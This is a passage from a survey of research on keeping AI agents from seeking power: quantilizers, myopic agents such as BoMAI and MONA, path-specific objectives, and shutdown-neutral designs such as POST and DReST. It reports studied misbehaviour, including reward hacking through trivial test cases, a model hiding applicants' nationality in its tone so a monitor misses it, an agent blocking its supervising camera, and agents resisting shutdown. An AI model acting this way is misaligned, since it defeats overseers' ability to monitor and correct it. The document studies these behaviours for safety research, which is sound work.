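An agent that stays close to a reference gets much of its safety from the reference, but staying close also limits what it can achieve. Suppose a person trying to cure a disease would think of a brilliant treatment one time in a billion. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would find it at most one time in ten million. The cap keeps both brilliant and catastrophic plans unlikely because people rarely come up with either. Cohen and colleagues concede a similar limit to their own remedy, which they expect to allow performance somewhat above the human level but not the best that a superhuman system could achieve.

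How much this matters depends on the task. Performing as well as the best 1% of human attempts would be more than enough for fetching milk, and probably for much office work. But if nobody has come close to solving a problem, even the best 1% of human attempts are nearly all failures.

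## Can an agent be made to ignore the later effects of its acts?

An agent that seeks power usually gives something up to get money, allies or control, and benefits later, when it uses them. A myopic agent, which gives no weight to later effects, would count what it gives up but not the later benefit, so it has less reason to seek power. Unlike a quantilizer, it does not need a record of ordinary behaviour to stay close to.

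Suppose the milk robot earns a reward of 1 at every step by running errands. It could instead spend ten steps taking over a dairy, earning nothing, and then collect 10 at every step forever. With a discount rate of γ = 0.9, the errands are worth 10 in total and the takeover about 35. With γ = 0.5, the errands are worth 2 and the takeover about 0.02, so the robot keeps running errands. But if the dairy yielded 10,000 per step, the takeover would be worth about 20 even at γ = 0.5. Heavy discounting shrinks later rewards but doesn't remove them, so a large enough reward can still make the takeover worth more than the errands.

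With a fixed episode, the agent adds up its rewards until the episode ends and ignores any that come later. If each errand is an episode of eight steps, the dairy is worthless to the robot, however much reward it would bring later. If the episode lasts 100 steps, taking over the dairy brings a total reward of 900, and the errands bring only 100.

Discounting and episodes change what the agent maximises, but developers can also change how training assigns credit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task reinforces the acts that led up to it, including much earlier ones. Developers can instead reinforce each act only by its immediate reward. Training then never rewards the system for setting up later gains, though the trained system may still plan ahead.

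### A myopic agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) contains the main formal result on myopia. Its agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step the agent prints text on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step. The next episode starts only when an operator is back inside and the door has locked.

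The agent picks its actions to maximise its total reward for the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who cannot leave the room until the episode is over and its rewards are settled. If the operator then gave the agent control of a bank or an army, that would add nothing to the total. The agent could still gain from power over things inside the room, including the operator.

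To learn how its world works, the agent starts with a very large set of world models, which are programs that predict the operator's replies and rewards, and gives each one a prior weight. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule and plans each episode with the single most probable model. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead. The probability that the mentor takes over is proportional to how much the agent expects to learn from it, up to a maximum of 1.

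Cohen and colleagues prove that the mentor's episodes become vanishingly rare, because the agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty and expects each of these episodes to remove some of it. The agent's predictions about its own plans and the mentor's become accurate, so in the limit it earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. They speculate that it would do far better than the mentor, but they don't prove this.

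### Two models that fit the same data

An agent with accurate predictions can still have a reason to seek power outside the room. Its world model might treat its reward as the number the operator enters or as the number stored in the computer's memory, and both versions make the same predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But an agent that believed the second version might try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that would eventually change the stored number. The ideal imitator had a similar problem with hypotheses that agree on all the data so far.

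Cohen and colleagues choose a prior that favours models in which the outside world does not change during an episode. Each model has unlimited working memory between episodes but only ℓ cells during one, and its prior weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.01, ten extra cells divide a model's weight by 10²⁰. A model can compute outside events after the episode ends, so it does not need memory for them during the episode. But a model in which the episode's rewards depend on outside events must compute those events during the episode, which should take more cells.

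The paper calls a model benign if the rewards it predicts match some feature of the real world that the agent's actions in that episode do not affect by way of the outside world. The safety theorem is:

P(from some episode onwards, the agent always plans with a benign model) → 1 as β → 0

In the proof, the agent's chosen model eventually becomes accurate. With a probability that approaches 1 as β shrinks, it also eventually needs no more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model. By assumption, any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than that, so the chosen model is eventually benign with the same probability.

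An agent that plans with a benign model sees no benefit in having money, followers or copies of itself outside the room, or in staying switched on after the episode ends. The theorem therefore covers all four kinds of power-seeking, but it doesn't cover power-seeking inside the room during the episode.

### Where the theorem is weak

The agent's set of models must include the true world and the mentor's true policy. To guarantee this, the set has to be enormous, for example all computable models, and the agent has to simulate the whole world many times. Cohen and colleagues call their algorithm "wildly intractable" and offer it as a guide for practical designs. A practical design would have a smaller set of models and would need its own proof.

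The assumption about memory is plausible but has little evidence behind it. The paper compares ten control tasks on a public leaderboard and finds that agents for larger environments tend to use wider neural networks. One environment described by 2 numbers needed a network 20 units wide, and one described by 24 numbers needed 1,600. However, an easier version of the second task, also described by 24 numbers, needed only 400, so width depends on more than the environment's size. The paper presents the comparison only as a sign that researchers can test the assumption. The assumption would fail if a model could predict the relevant outside events without storing much about them.

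The theorem assumes that the room does not leak and that nobody has tampered with the computer. To prevent leaks, the proposed design puts the operator in a glass box, surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum and a second concrete box with a metal cage that blocks radio waves. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up everything, including the operator. According to the paper, a nation or a large company could afford this, and the operator's job would be much safer than coal mining.

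The guarantee holds only in the limit, and no formal result covers how the agent behaves before then. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. A stricter memory penalty makes a benign model more likely in the end, but it may also delay learning. It can lower the true model's starting weight, and the paper's bound on how often the mentor must step in grows as that weight falls.

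Even a perfectly unambitious agent would have a reason to mislead the operator, because it gains from an answer that convinces the operator before the door opens, whether or not the answer is right. If it proposes a cancer treatment, what the treatment does to patients has no effect on its reward. The paper suggests asking the agent in the next episode for the best argument against its own proposal, so that operators become better judges. The paper also considers blackmail, in which the agent threatens to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward, and replies that the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. That works against an open threat, but not against bad advice that the operator believes, and a boxed agent is useful only if people act on some of its advice.

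### Approval in place of foresight

An agent that ignored the future would be bad at most jobs. The milk robot gets no milk on its first step towards the shop, so it would have no reason to take that step. In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way round this, which he called approval-directed agents. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* describes such an agent as picking the action that its operator would, on reflection, consider best. The robot's owner looks ahead and expects a trip to the shop to lead to milk, so she would approve of the trip, and the robot goes because she would approve. It would take over a dairy only if she approved of that.

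Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this idea into a training method, whose name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action *a* that maximises its immediate reward plus everything it can expect to collect later. MONA trains it to maximise

r_I(*s*, *a*) + r_A(*s*, *a*)

where *s* is the current state, r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action actually leads to.

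The paper compares the two methods using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with nodes for the agent's decision, its rewards and other relevant variables, and arrows that show what affects what. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) showed how to use such a graph to identify what an agent might have an incentive to control. For a single decision, a variable can be worth controlling only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to a reward the agent is maximising. Such chains run through every later state and reward under ordinary reinforcement learning, but stop at the present step under MONA. A MONA agent therefore has no incentive to control later states, though it does have one to influence the overseer's current estimate.

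Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA need not reduce performance if the overseer's estimates are perfect. If the estimates accurately predict how an expert would do from the next state on, the agent does at least as well as the expert. At each step it picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards, whereas an imitator would only copy the expert's choice. The agent can therefore do better than an imitator, because people can often recognise a good step that they would not have thought of.

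### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues tested for what they call multi-step reward hacking, which uses a series of actions that work only in combination. In each test, they gave MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning the same rewards, and the two methods differed only in whether later rewards could reinforce earlier actions.

In the first test, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement in training. Another copy of the model judged whether the test cases were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was typically writing the same trivial test case ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and wrote code that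 returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less reward in training than the ordinary agent but did better on a separate set of good test cases. The result held across ten runs of each method.

In the second test, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent beat that score, although a monitor looking for references to nationality found almost none. The agent had learned to write favourable summaries for Welsh applicants and doubtful ones for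 English applicants with the same finances. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the change had little effect on its score.

In one run, the researchers mistakenly rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the ordinary agent still hid the information in the tone of its summaries. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training. So the experiment shows that ordinary training can produce hidden signals between steps, but not that the monitor caused them.

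The third test is the closest to power-seeking because the agent can disable its own supervision. The agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole on a small grid. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent earns a reward of 1 for each box and can block the camera with one of them. With a long enough planning horizon, the agent blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes. With a horizon of one step and good approval, it pushed in one box and stopped. When the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera, training with MONA removed that behavior.

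These results support the claim that cutting off later rewards removes an incentive that affects what agents learn in ordinary training. But the two language-model tests had only two steps each, and the "overseer" in the grid was a calculation based on the desired behaviour, with random errors added in some runs. When those errors were larger, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

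### When the overseer does the planning

MONA moves long-term planning from the agent to whoever approves its actions, so the method's safety depends on the approver's judgment. In a variation on the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues had a separate, unchanging copy of the model read the summary and make a decision, then based the approval on that decision. The agent's own later decision no longer affected the reward for the summary, but the agent again learned to signal nationality through tone because the copy responded to it.

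The paper suggests several ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The overseer could approve only actions that fit a plan she could carry out herself. She could approve any action whose usefulness she understands, which allows more actions but is still fairly safe. She could consult a better forecaster, such as a prediction market. But traders who noticed that a summary secretly revealed nationality might correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then unknowingly approve the trick. If she waited until the task was finished and based her approval on the final reward, MONA would be the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

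An AI overseer with long-term goals could approve steps that increased its own power, and a perfectly myopic agent would carry them out. MONA reduces the agent's incentive to plan for power, but it doesn't help if the overseer seeks power.

### Ignoring only some effects

A myopic agent ignores every later effect of its acts, including useful ones. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes that an agent ignore only the effects that run through "delicate" parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs. A part is delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it.

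In a diagram of the agent's decision, arrows run from its action to ordinary facts about the world and to the delicate variable, and from both of these to its reward. The designers remove the arrow from the action to the delicate variable by scoring each action as if that variable had developed as it would have under some default action. The agent still gets credit for results it brings about in other ways, even much later ones.

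In the paper's example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The designers can instead calculate rewards as if the person stayed on the path whatever the agent did. Pushing then gains nothing, and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, however, the agent takes the short way and earns 10 without stopping to help, because nothing in its objective makes it do so.

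Farquhar, Carey and Everitt emphasise that an agent with no incentive to change something may still change it. They simulated a service that recommends articles to users, whose interests shift towards whatever they see. Their method slowed this shift but did not stop it, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations changed what users liked. The method is safe only if the protected variable is *stable*, meaning that accidental side effects are unlikely to do much harm. They know of no general way to prove that a variable is stable.

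To prevent power-seeking in this way, designers would have to specify which variables give an agent power. An off switch or a bank account is easy to name, but an agent can influence people through almost any variable. Designers would also have to estimate what would have happened under the default action. Experiments alone cannot reveal this for effects that take more than one step, so designers need a good simulator or further assumptions.

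### Power that pays off quickly

A short horizon doesn't prevent power-seeking if gaining power helps the agent within that horizon. An agent that trades shares or breaks into computers might gain a great deal of control in minutes. Farquhar and colleagues say that each step should be small enough, with a margin of safety, that the agent could not use it to do unacceptable damage. They add that this limit may be tight for strongly superhuman systems, and nobody knows how tight.

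They also consider a compromise in which the agent looks *M* steps ahead and relies on approval after that. Longer horizons usually improve performance and increase the risk of hacking, but not always. In one small example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the path that looks better over two steps turns out badly. An agent can also begin a long scheme by accident if the first moves happen to be rewarded early. The authors think this is much less dangerous than searching for such schemes, but because of it they can't prove that a horizon of *M* steps rules out schemes longer than *M*.

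An agent that ignores the later effects of its acts also ignores later harm. A robot that cares only about the next ten minutes has no reason to take over a dairy, but it might leave the stove on when it goes out. With MONA, the overseer has to notice such problems and withhold approval.

### Plans that outlast training

Myopic training does not guarantee a myopic agent. Developers train language models to predict text one small piece at a time, yet the models write coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA only removes the incentive that reinforcement learning provides. If developers give a model a lasting character, it may pursue schemes that its training never rewarded. In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo similarly warned that a system trained myopically might learn to optimise on its own.

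Approval could even encourage an agent to form long-term goals of its own, because a good overseer approves of actions that help in the long run, and an agent with such goals might earn approval by choosing those actions. It would behave like a myopic agent as long as its plans matched the overseer's. Similarly, the CoinRun agent that ran to the end of the level looked like one that was pursuing the coin. The MONA experiments cannot settle whether approval has this effect, because they tested agents on the kinds of task used in training, where long-term goals of their own would have had little chance to show.

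### The value of looking ahead

Myopia also hurts an agent's performance more as tasks get longer. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026), a preprint from the company Oro AI, tested 16 leading models by putting them in charge of buying produce for simulated wholesalers over 90 days. In most of the tasks, customers who received less than they had ordered cut their orders over the following weeks.

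Only three models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule, which made $6,412 a quarter. The best model earned $7,749, a scripted expert $10,795, and a program given information about the future $16,923. The nine models examined more closely had 323 quarters in which short deliveries drove customers away. They noted this link in writing in only 69 of those quarters, and in only 12 of the 69 they also protected all their customers within three days.

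Bansal and colleagues then trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on records and restarted episodes from other simulated businesses. When tested in a business it had never seen, the trained model went back on protecting customers 1.0 times per quarter, down from 5.8 before training. The share of quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from 25% to 8%. The gain in profit was uncertain, at $1,489 with a standard error of $1,133, and the model still lost money on average. Earlier training on daily restocking scores had raised those scores but worsened results over the 90 days. Companies that want agents to run a business for months therefore have a commercial reason to train them to look ahead, even if current methods are imperfect.

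Still, the fixed rule and the scripted expert did well without learning any foresight, because their designers had built it in. An overseer who knew the trade could do the same for a MONA agent by approving orders that kept customers supplied. This is harder when nobody understands a task well enough to see why a step is good. Farquhar and colleagues cite Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought it was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems, because they think people can still catch most reward hacking before it does catastrophic harm.

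## Can an agent be made neutral about when it is shut down?

A myopic agent has little reason to resist being shut down, but it is also bad at long tasks. A narrower change would remove only the agent's interest in how long it keeps running, so it could still plan months ahead while letting its owner switch it off at any time.

### The shutdown problem

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) lists four requirements that Nate Soares and colleagues set in 2015 for what they called a corrigible agent. It should tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It should not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, when they break. And it should preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes.

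In 2024 Elliott Thornley, who works on decision theory and AI safety, gave a narrower version. The agent must shut down when someone presses the button, must not try to prevent or cause the button press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. One could also try to deny the agent any means of resisting. His earlier post, *The shutdown problem*, argues that this would be difficult and have drawbacks, since there is much to gain from giving agents web browsers, text channels and robot limbs. He instead looks for motives that would keep an agent both useful and willing to stop.

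Thornley's 2024 theorem shows why such motives are hard to find. Suppose an agent can leave the button alone, in which case someone presses it with probability 0.5. It can also interfere to lower that probability to 0.1, or try to press the button itself, which raises it to 0.9. If the agent values staying on at 10 and being off at 4, leaving the button alone is worth 7, preventing the press 9.4 and pressing 4.6. If we exchange the two values, pressing is worth 9.4. The theorem covers any agent that meets six conditions:

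- Its preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It never likes an option less because the better of two results has become more likely.
- It does not mind how probability is divided between results it is indifferent between.
- It plans by predicting what it would do later.
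- It cares about what follows from interfering with the button, not about the interference itself.

Such an agent reliably prevents the button from being pressed whenever it prefers what it expects to happen without a press to what it expects to happen with one. If it has the opposite preference, it reliably causes the button to be pressed.

That leaves the case in which the agent has no preference. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, point out that theorems of this kind also assume complete preferences. Given any two options, an agent with complete preferences either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. If it is indifferent, the slightest improvement to either option makes the agent prefer that option.

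A small change in what an agent expects to achieve can therefore end its indifference to shutdown. Suppose the milk robot is indifferent between a short life in which it delivers 5 cartons and a long life in which it delivers 50. It prefers a long life with 51 cartons to one with 50, so it must also prefer the long life with 51 to the short life with 5. It would then have a reason to resist shutdown, just as it would have a reason to seek shutdown if it expected to deliver only 49 cartons in the long life. Making it indifferent between the short life and every long life wouldn't solve the problem, because it would then have to be indifferent between delivering 50 cartons and 51, and would no longer care about its job.

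### Making shutdown the goal

Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson accept that the agent will have a preference about shutdown and propose making it prefer to be shut down. Their shutdown-seeking AI does useful work as a means to its goal of being off. The milk robot might fetch the milk because its owner will press the button once the milk is in the fridge.

It is difficult to keep the agent working until it is shut down. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents (2024)* describes an older design by Martin and colleagues in which every state has a negative reward except being off, which has a reward of 0. An agent that knows its environment and maximises this reward shuts itself down as soon as it can, which is fairly safe but not very useful. Thornley and colleagues observe that if people guard the off button, the agent might behave badly on purpose so that someone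 switches it off. It might also do serious harm to make sure that nobody could ever switch it on again. The design therefore gives the agent no reason to keep itself running, but it may give the agent a reason to take control from the people who decide when it is shut down.

### Holding the agent on the knife edge

Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, adds a correcting term to the agent's utility function so that shutting down always has the same expected utility as carrying on. If the agent expects a utility of 50 from carrying on and 5 from shutting down, the term adds 45 to the utility of shutting down. If the expected utility of carrying on rises to 51, the term rises to 46.

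Armstrong also co-wrote the 2015 paper with Soares, which identified serious faults in the idea. Such an agent acts as if shutdown were impossible, so it has no incentive to preserve its ability to shut down safely. For example, a robot won't spend a penny to mend a frayed wire in its off switch. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, adds that the agent will make long-term investments even when it is extremely likely to be shut down before they pay off. Suppose a discount card costs 5 and saves 20 over a year, and the robot is 99% sure that its owner will switch it off tomorrow. The robot buys the card anyway, because the correcting term credits it on shutdown with whatever it would have gained by carrying on. Thornley also objects that proposals of this type specify a utility function but no method for training an agent to have it.

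### Preferences with gaps

Thornley's own proposal gives up completeness. He wants developers to train agents to satisfy Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time from start to shutdown. A POST agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

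Here, an agent prefers X to Y if it reliably picks X when offered both, and lacks a preference if it sometimes picks X and sometimes Y. A POST robot always takes 6 cartons over 5 if both come with a short life, and 51 over 50 if both come with a long life. But it chooses at random between a short life with 5 cartons and a long life with 50, even if the long life improves to 51. This kind of gap in its preferences persists when one option gets slightly better, whereas indifference would give way to a preference for the improved option. Some decision theorists think that gaps expose an agent to money pumps, which are series of trades that leave it worse off.

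An agent that chose at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it would be alarming. Thornley replies that an agent in the wider world always chooses between lotteries that give every possible lifespan some chance, never between a certain short lifespan and a certain long one. Resistance might fail, and an owner who intends to press the button might be called away. Thornley argues that a competent agent has to see its options this way, because if it gave some lifespan a probability of zero, no later evidence could raise that probability, and the agent would accept ruinous bets against that lifespan.

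To extend the argument from lives to lotteries, Thornley assumes that an agent with no preference between some results will not give anything up to make one of them more likely than another. His example is an ice-cream shop that gives away a flavour chosen by spinning a wheel. If you had no preference between any of the flavours, you would not pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel. He expects training to teach agents this behaviour in any case. For example, a user who doesn't care which of two identical cups of coffee a robot fetches won't want it to bribe the barista for the one on the right.

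Together with POST and a few other conditions that Thornley expects competent agents to meet, this assumption implies what he calls Neutrality. Neutrality applies when the same lengths are possible under two options. If one option is at least as good as the other for every possible length, and better for at least one, the agent chooses it, even if the two options make those lengths more or less likely.

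### A worked case

Suppose the milk robot earns 10 units in a short life and 100 in a long one. If it leaves the button alone, it has a 0.9 chance of a short life. Resisting lowers that chance to 0.1 but also lowers its earnings by one unit, whether its life is short or long.

| | Leave the button alone | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Units in a short life | 10 | 9 |
| Units in a long life | 100 | 99 |
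| Chance of a short life | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Expected units | 19 | 90 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown because its expected payoff is 90 if it resists and 19 if it does not. A neutral agent compares the payoffs separately for each length of life. Resisting would lower its payoff from 10 to 9 in a short life and from 100 to 99 in a long one, so it leaves the button alone. It can know that resisting would make a long life more likely, but it gives that fact no weight. Its makers therefore do not need to instil a false belief that shutdown is impossible or beyond its control.

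The general result also requires that the agent never choose an option when it prefers another available one, and that resisting shutdown leave it no better off at any length and worse off at some, as in the table. Thornley thinks that resisting almost always meets the second condition, because it takes time, energy or computing capacity that the agent could have used to pursue its goals. By the same reasoning, a neutral agent won't give up anything to bring about its own shutdown, so it has no reason to misbehave in the hope of being switched off. It also won't give up anything to repair a broken off switch unless its makers have given it some other reason to, so neutrality alone doesn't meet Soares's demand for repairs.

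### Planning without caring how long

Many decisions help if the agent runs for one length of time and hurt if it runs for another. Thornley describes an agent that looks after a user's bank balance. It can add $1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. The first option is better if the agent is shut down early and the second is better if it is shut down late, so Neutrality doesn't determine which one it chooses.

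Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent maximises expected utility but ignores the probabilities of the different lengths. It works out the expected utility of an option X within each length *l*, written u_*l*(X_*l*), and picks the option with the highest total:

Σ u_*l*(X_*l*)

The quick dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the investment scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. For the milk robot, leaving the button alone scores 110 and resisting scores 108.

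Adding these numbers makes sense only if units in short and long lives are on a common scale. The makers can set that scale by training the agent to be indifferent between two lotteries, each with an equal chance of a short or a long life. One pays an extra dollar if the life is short, and the other pays it if the life is long. By changing the size of one payment, the makers can get the agent to act as if long lives were more or less likely, and so to plan sensibly for the length the makers expect. But the agent never treats its own actions as changing those odds. Thornley compares it to a person who is certain that nothing they do affects their chance of dying at any moment. If that chance is small, they still save money and finish projects, but they see no point in trying to live longer.

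An agent that is neutral about when it is shut down still has reason to avoid damage, because the length of its life depends on when the shutdown signal arrives, not when it breaks. Thornley imagines a rubbish-collecting robot that will receive the signal at step 5 whatever it does. If it crosses a busy road at once, it has a 50% chance of earning 4 and a 50% chance of earning nothing, for an expected value of 2. If it waits for a gap in the cars, it earns 3 for certain, so it waits.

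### Gains at every length

Suppose the milk robot could also take over the neighbour's dairy, which would bring it 20 units in a short life and 200 in a long one. Both are more than it would get by leaving the dairy alone, so a neutral robot would take over the dairy, even if the theft made early shutdown nearly certain. The takeover doesn't have to bring more milk in both cases. If it brought only 5 units in a short life but 150 in a long one, the total of 155 would still be more than the 110 from leaving the dairy alone, and a robot that satisfied Neutrality+ would go ahead.

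Thornley doesn't claim otherwise. In his example, the money-making agent can work honestly for $1 or steal $2. It then has a 99% chance of running for another step if it worked honestly, but only a 1% chance if it stole. In that step it would earn $100. Stealing earns a dollar more whether or not the agent runs for another step, so a neutral agent steals. Thornley calls this recklessness and accepts it as a drawback.

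His answer is that people can switch the agent off and retrain it. Once they have taught it to avoid illegal acts, it prefers working to stealing at every length, so it works. On this view, the makers need to get only POST right at the first attempt and can correct the agent's other preferences over as many attempts as they like. This is an advantage over a design that has to be right in every respect from the start, but it assumes that people notice the theft in time and that the harm is not already permanent. POST also addresses only the avoidance of shutdown, so the makers need other ways to stop the agent from gathering resources and taking control from people.

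These kinds of power-seeking aren't always easy to separate. Thornley imagines an agent that wants only paperclips and builds its factory on the most convenient site, which happens to be on top of its only shutdown button. Resisting shutdown takes no extra effort because it is a by-product of the agent's work. He calls this resistance accidental and recommends several independent ways of shutting the agent down, so that it is extremely unlikely to block them all by chance. This seems adequate for factories, but it is less reassuring when the agent can further its goal by gaining influence over the people who control the switches, since that could disable several switches at once.

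### When resisting brings good news

Resisting can also stop being a disadvantage because of what the agent learns from surviving. Christian Tarsney and Ryan Greenblatt suggested cases of this kind to Thornley. Suppose the milk robot resists, finds itself still running later, and takes this as evidence that it is powerful and could earn 150 units in a long life rather than 99. Resisting then scores 9 + 150 = 159, against 110 for not resisting, so Neutrality+ favours resisting.

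Thornley expects such cases to do little harm. If the robot allows shutdown and nobody presses the button, that is also good news for the robot, because it suggests that people are content to let it work. He expects this effect to be larger, because agents will probably be less sure of people's cooperation than of their own power. He also expects the agent to prefer feeble resistance to determined resistance, because surviving after a feeble attempt is stronger evidence of power. In his example, the feeble attempt lowers the chance of early shutdown only from 0.9 to 0.8999. These predictions are reasonable, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them.

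A related problem, which Soares and colleagues called managing the news, arises when an agent can commit itself in advance. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether an agent's third step earns $0 or $3. After the bad result, people will leave it running, but after the good result, they will probably switch it off before it can earn the $3. The agent could build a helper that resists shutdown only after the good result. More of its long lives would then be profitable, raising the average earnings in a long life from $2.50 to about $3.33, with no change in a short life. A neutral agent would build a free helper. If the helper costs $1, the average falls to about $2.33, and the agent doesn't build it. Thornley concludes that people should make such commitments expensive. He adds that a neutral agent would commit itself in the cheapest way, which will usually be to do so openly.

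### Paying less for repetition

To train an agent to satisfy POST, Thornley and colleagues devised a reward called DReST, or Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent plays the same short game many times in a row. Each time, it can finish early or do something that makes the game last longer. The more often it has already chosen a given length, the less it earns for choosing that length again. In round *i*, collecting a coin of value *c* brings a reward of

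λ^(N − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, N is how many times the agent has already chosen the current length, *k* is how many lengths are available, and *m* is the most the agent could collect at that length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the long one three times in a row. In the fourth round, the multiplier is about 0.85 if it chooses the long length again and about 1.17 if it chooses the short one.

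An agent that remembered earlier rounds could alternate between lengths. The researchers prevent this by making every round look the same to the agent, so its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and collect as much as possible at whichever length it gets. They prove that every policy that maximises the DReST reward over a series of two or more rounds does both.

The test environments were gridworlds, small boards on which the agent moves one square at a time. In the main one, a game lasts four steps unless the agent moves onto a button that adds four more. The best coin it can collect is worth 2 in a short game and 3 in a long one. The team trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward for coins, each for 131,072 rounds.

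They scored the agents on two measures. *Usefulness* is the share of coin value the agent collects out of the total available at the length it chose. *Neutrality* is the entropy of its choice of length, which is 1 if it picks each of two lengths half the time and 0 if it always picks the same one.

| Average after training | Ordinary reward | DReST |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Neutrality | 0.20 | 0.99 |

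The ordinary agents almost always pressed the button that delayed shutdown, while the DReST agents pressed it about half the time. The two groups learned to collect coins about equally fast, so Thornley and colleagues conclude that the "shutdownability tax" was small in this setting.

Dividing by *m* requires knowing how much an agent could earn at each length, which nobody will know exactly for a complicated job. The team therefore dropped this division in another gridworld and varied one coin's value while the other stayed at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as the varied coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. A neutrality of 0.5 still means picking one length about 89% of the time. Thornley and colleagues argue that this may be enough, because someone who decides by tossing a biased coin still has no reason to give anything up to bias it further.

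In these gridworlds, the agents could predict exactly how each move would affect the length of the game. The experiments show that DReST can train an agent to choose a length at random, but not that such an agent will refuse to give anything up to change the odds of shutdown, which is the behaviour that matters outside the laboratory.

### Larger agents and language models

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Thornley, tested the method on neural networks and on tasks that were not part of training. In the first version of their paper, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, DReST agents had 11% higher usefulness on new gridworlds than agents trained with an ordinary reward when both used the common training algorithm PPO, and 18% higher when both used another, A2C. A fine-tuned language model reached the maximum usefulness and nearly the maximum neutrality. DReST may therefore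 not reduce usefulness by this measure, though the measure doesn't count whatever the agent loses by choosing a short game.

A different version reports results for two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and includes the test that the gridworld study lacked. The researchers put the models in an unfamiliar setting where they could pay to influence when shutdown occurred. Before DReST training, Qwen paid with an average probability of 0.62 and Llama with one of 0.42. After it, Qwen's average was 0.30 and Llama's was 0.23. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to 0% for Llama.

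This is encouraging because what Qwen learned from choosing lengths apparently carried over to refusing costs. But a perfectly neutral agent would never pay, and Qwen still did so with a probability of 0.30. After this training, a model that always gave its most probable answer would hardly ever pay, but language models usually sample their answers, and a model that does so would pay fairly often. An agent that makes many decisions needs to resist successfully only once. *Towards shutdownable agents*, a post on the same project, describes training with four other models, the largest of them gpt-oss-20b.

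### Can a language model choose at random?

POST training relies on random choice as the sign that an agent lacks a preference, but language models are bad at choosing at random. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked three Gemini models 1,024 times to act as a security patrol and inspect one of four servers, each with equal probability. An attacker who targets the least-inspected server should succeed 75% of the time against a random patrol, but the success rate against these models was between 96.6% and 99.9%.

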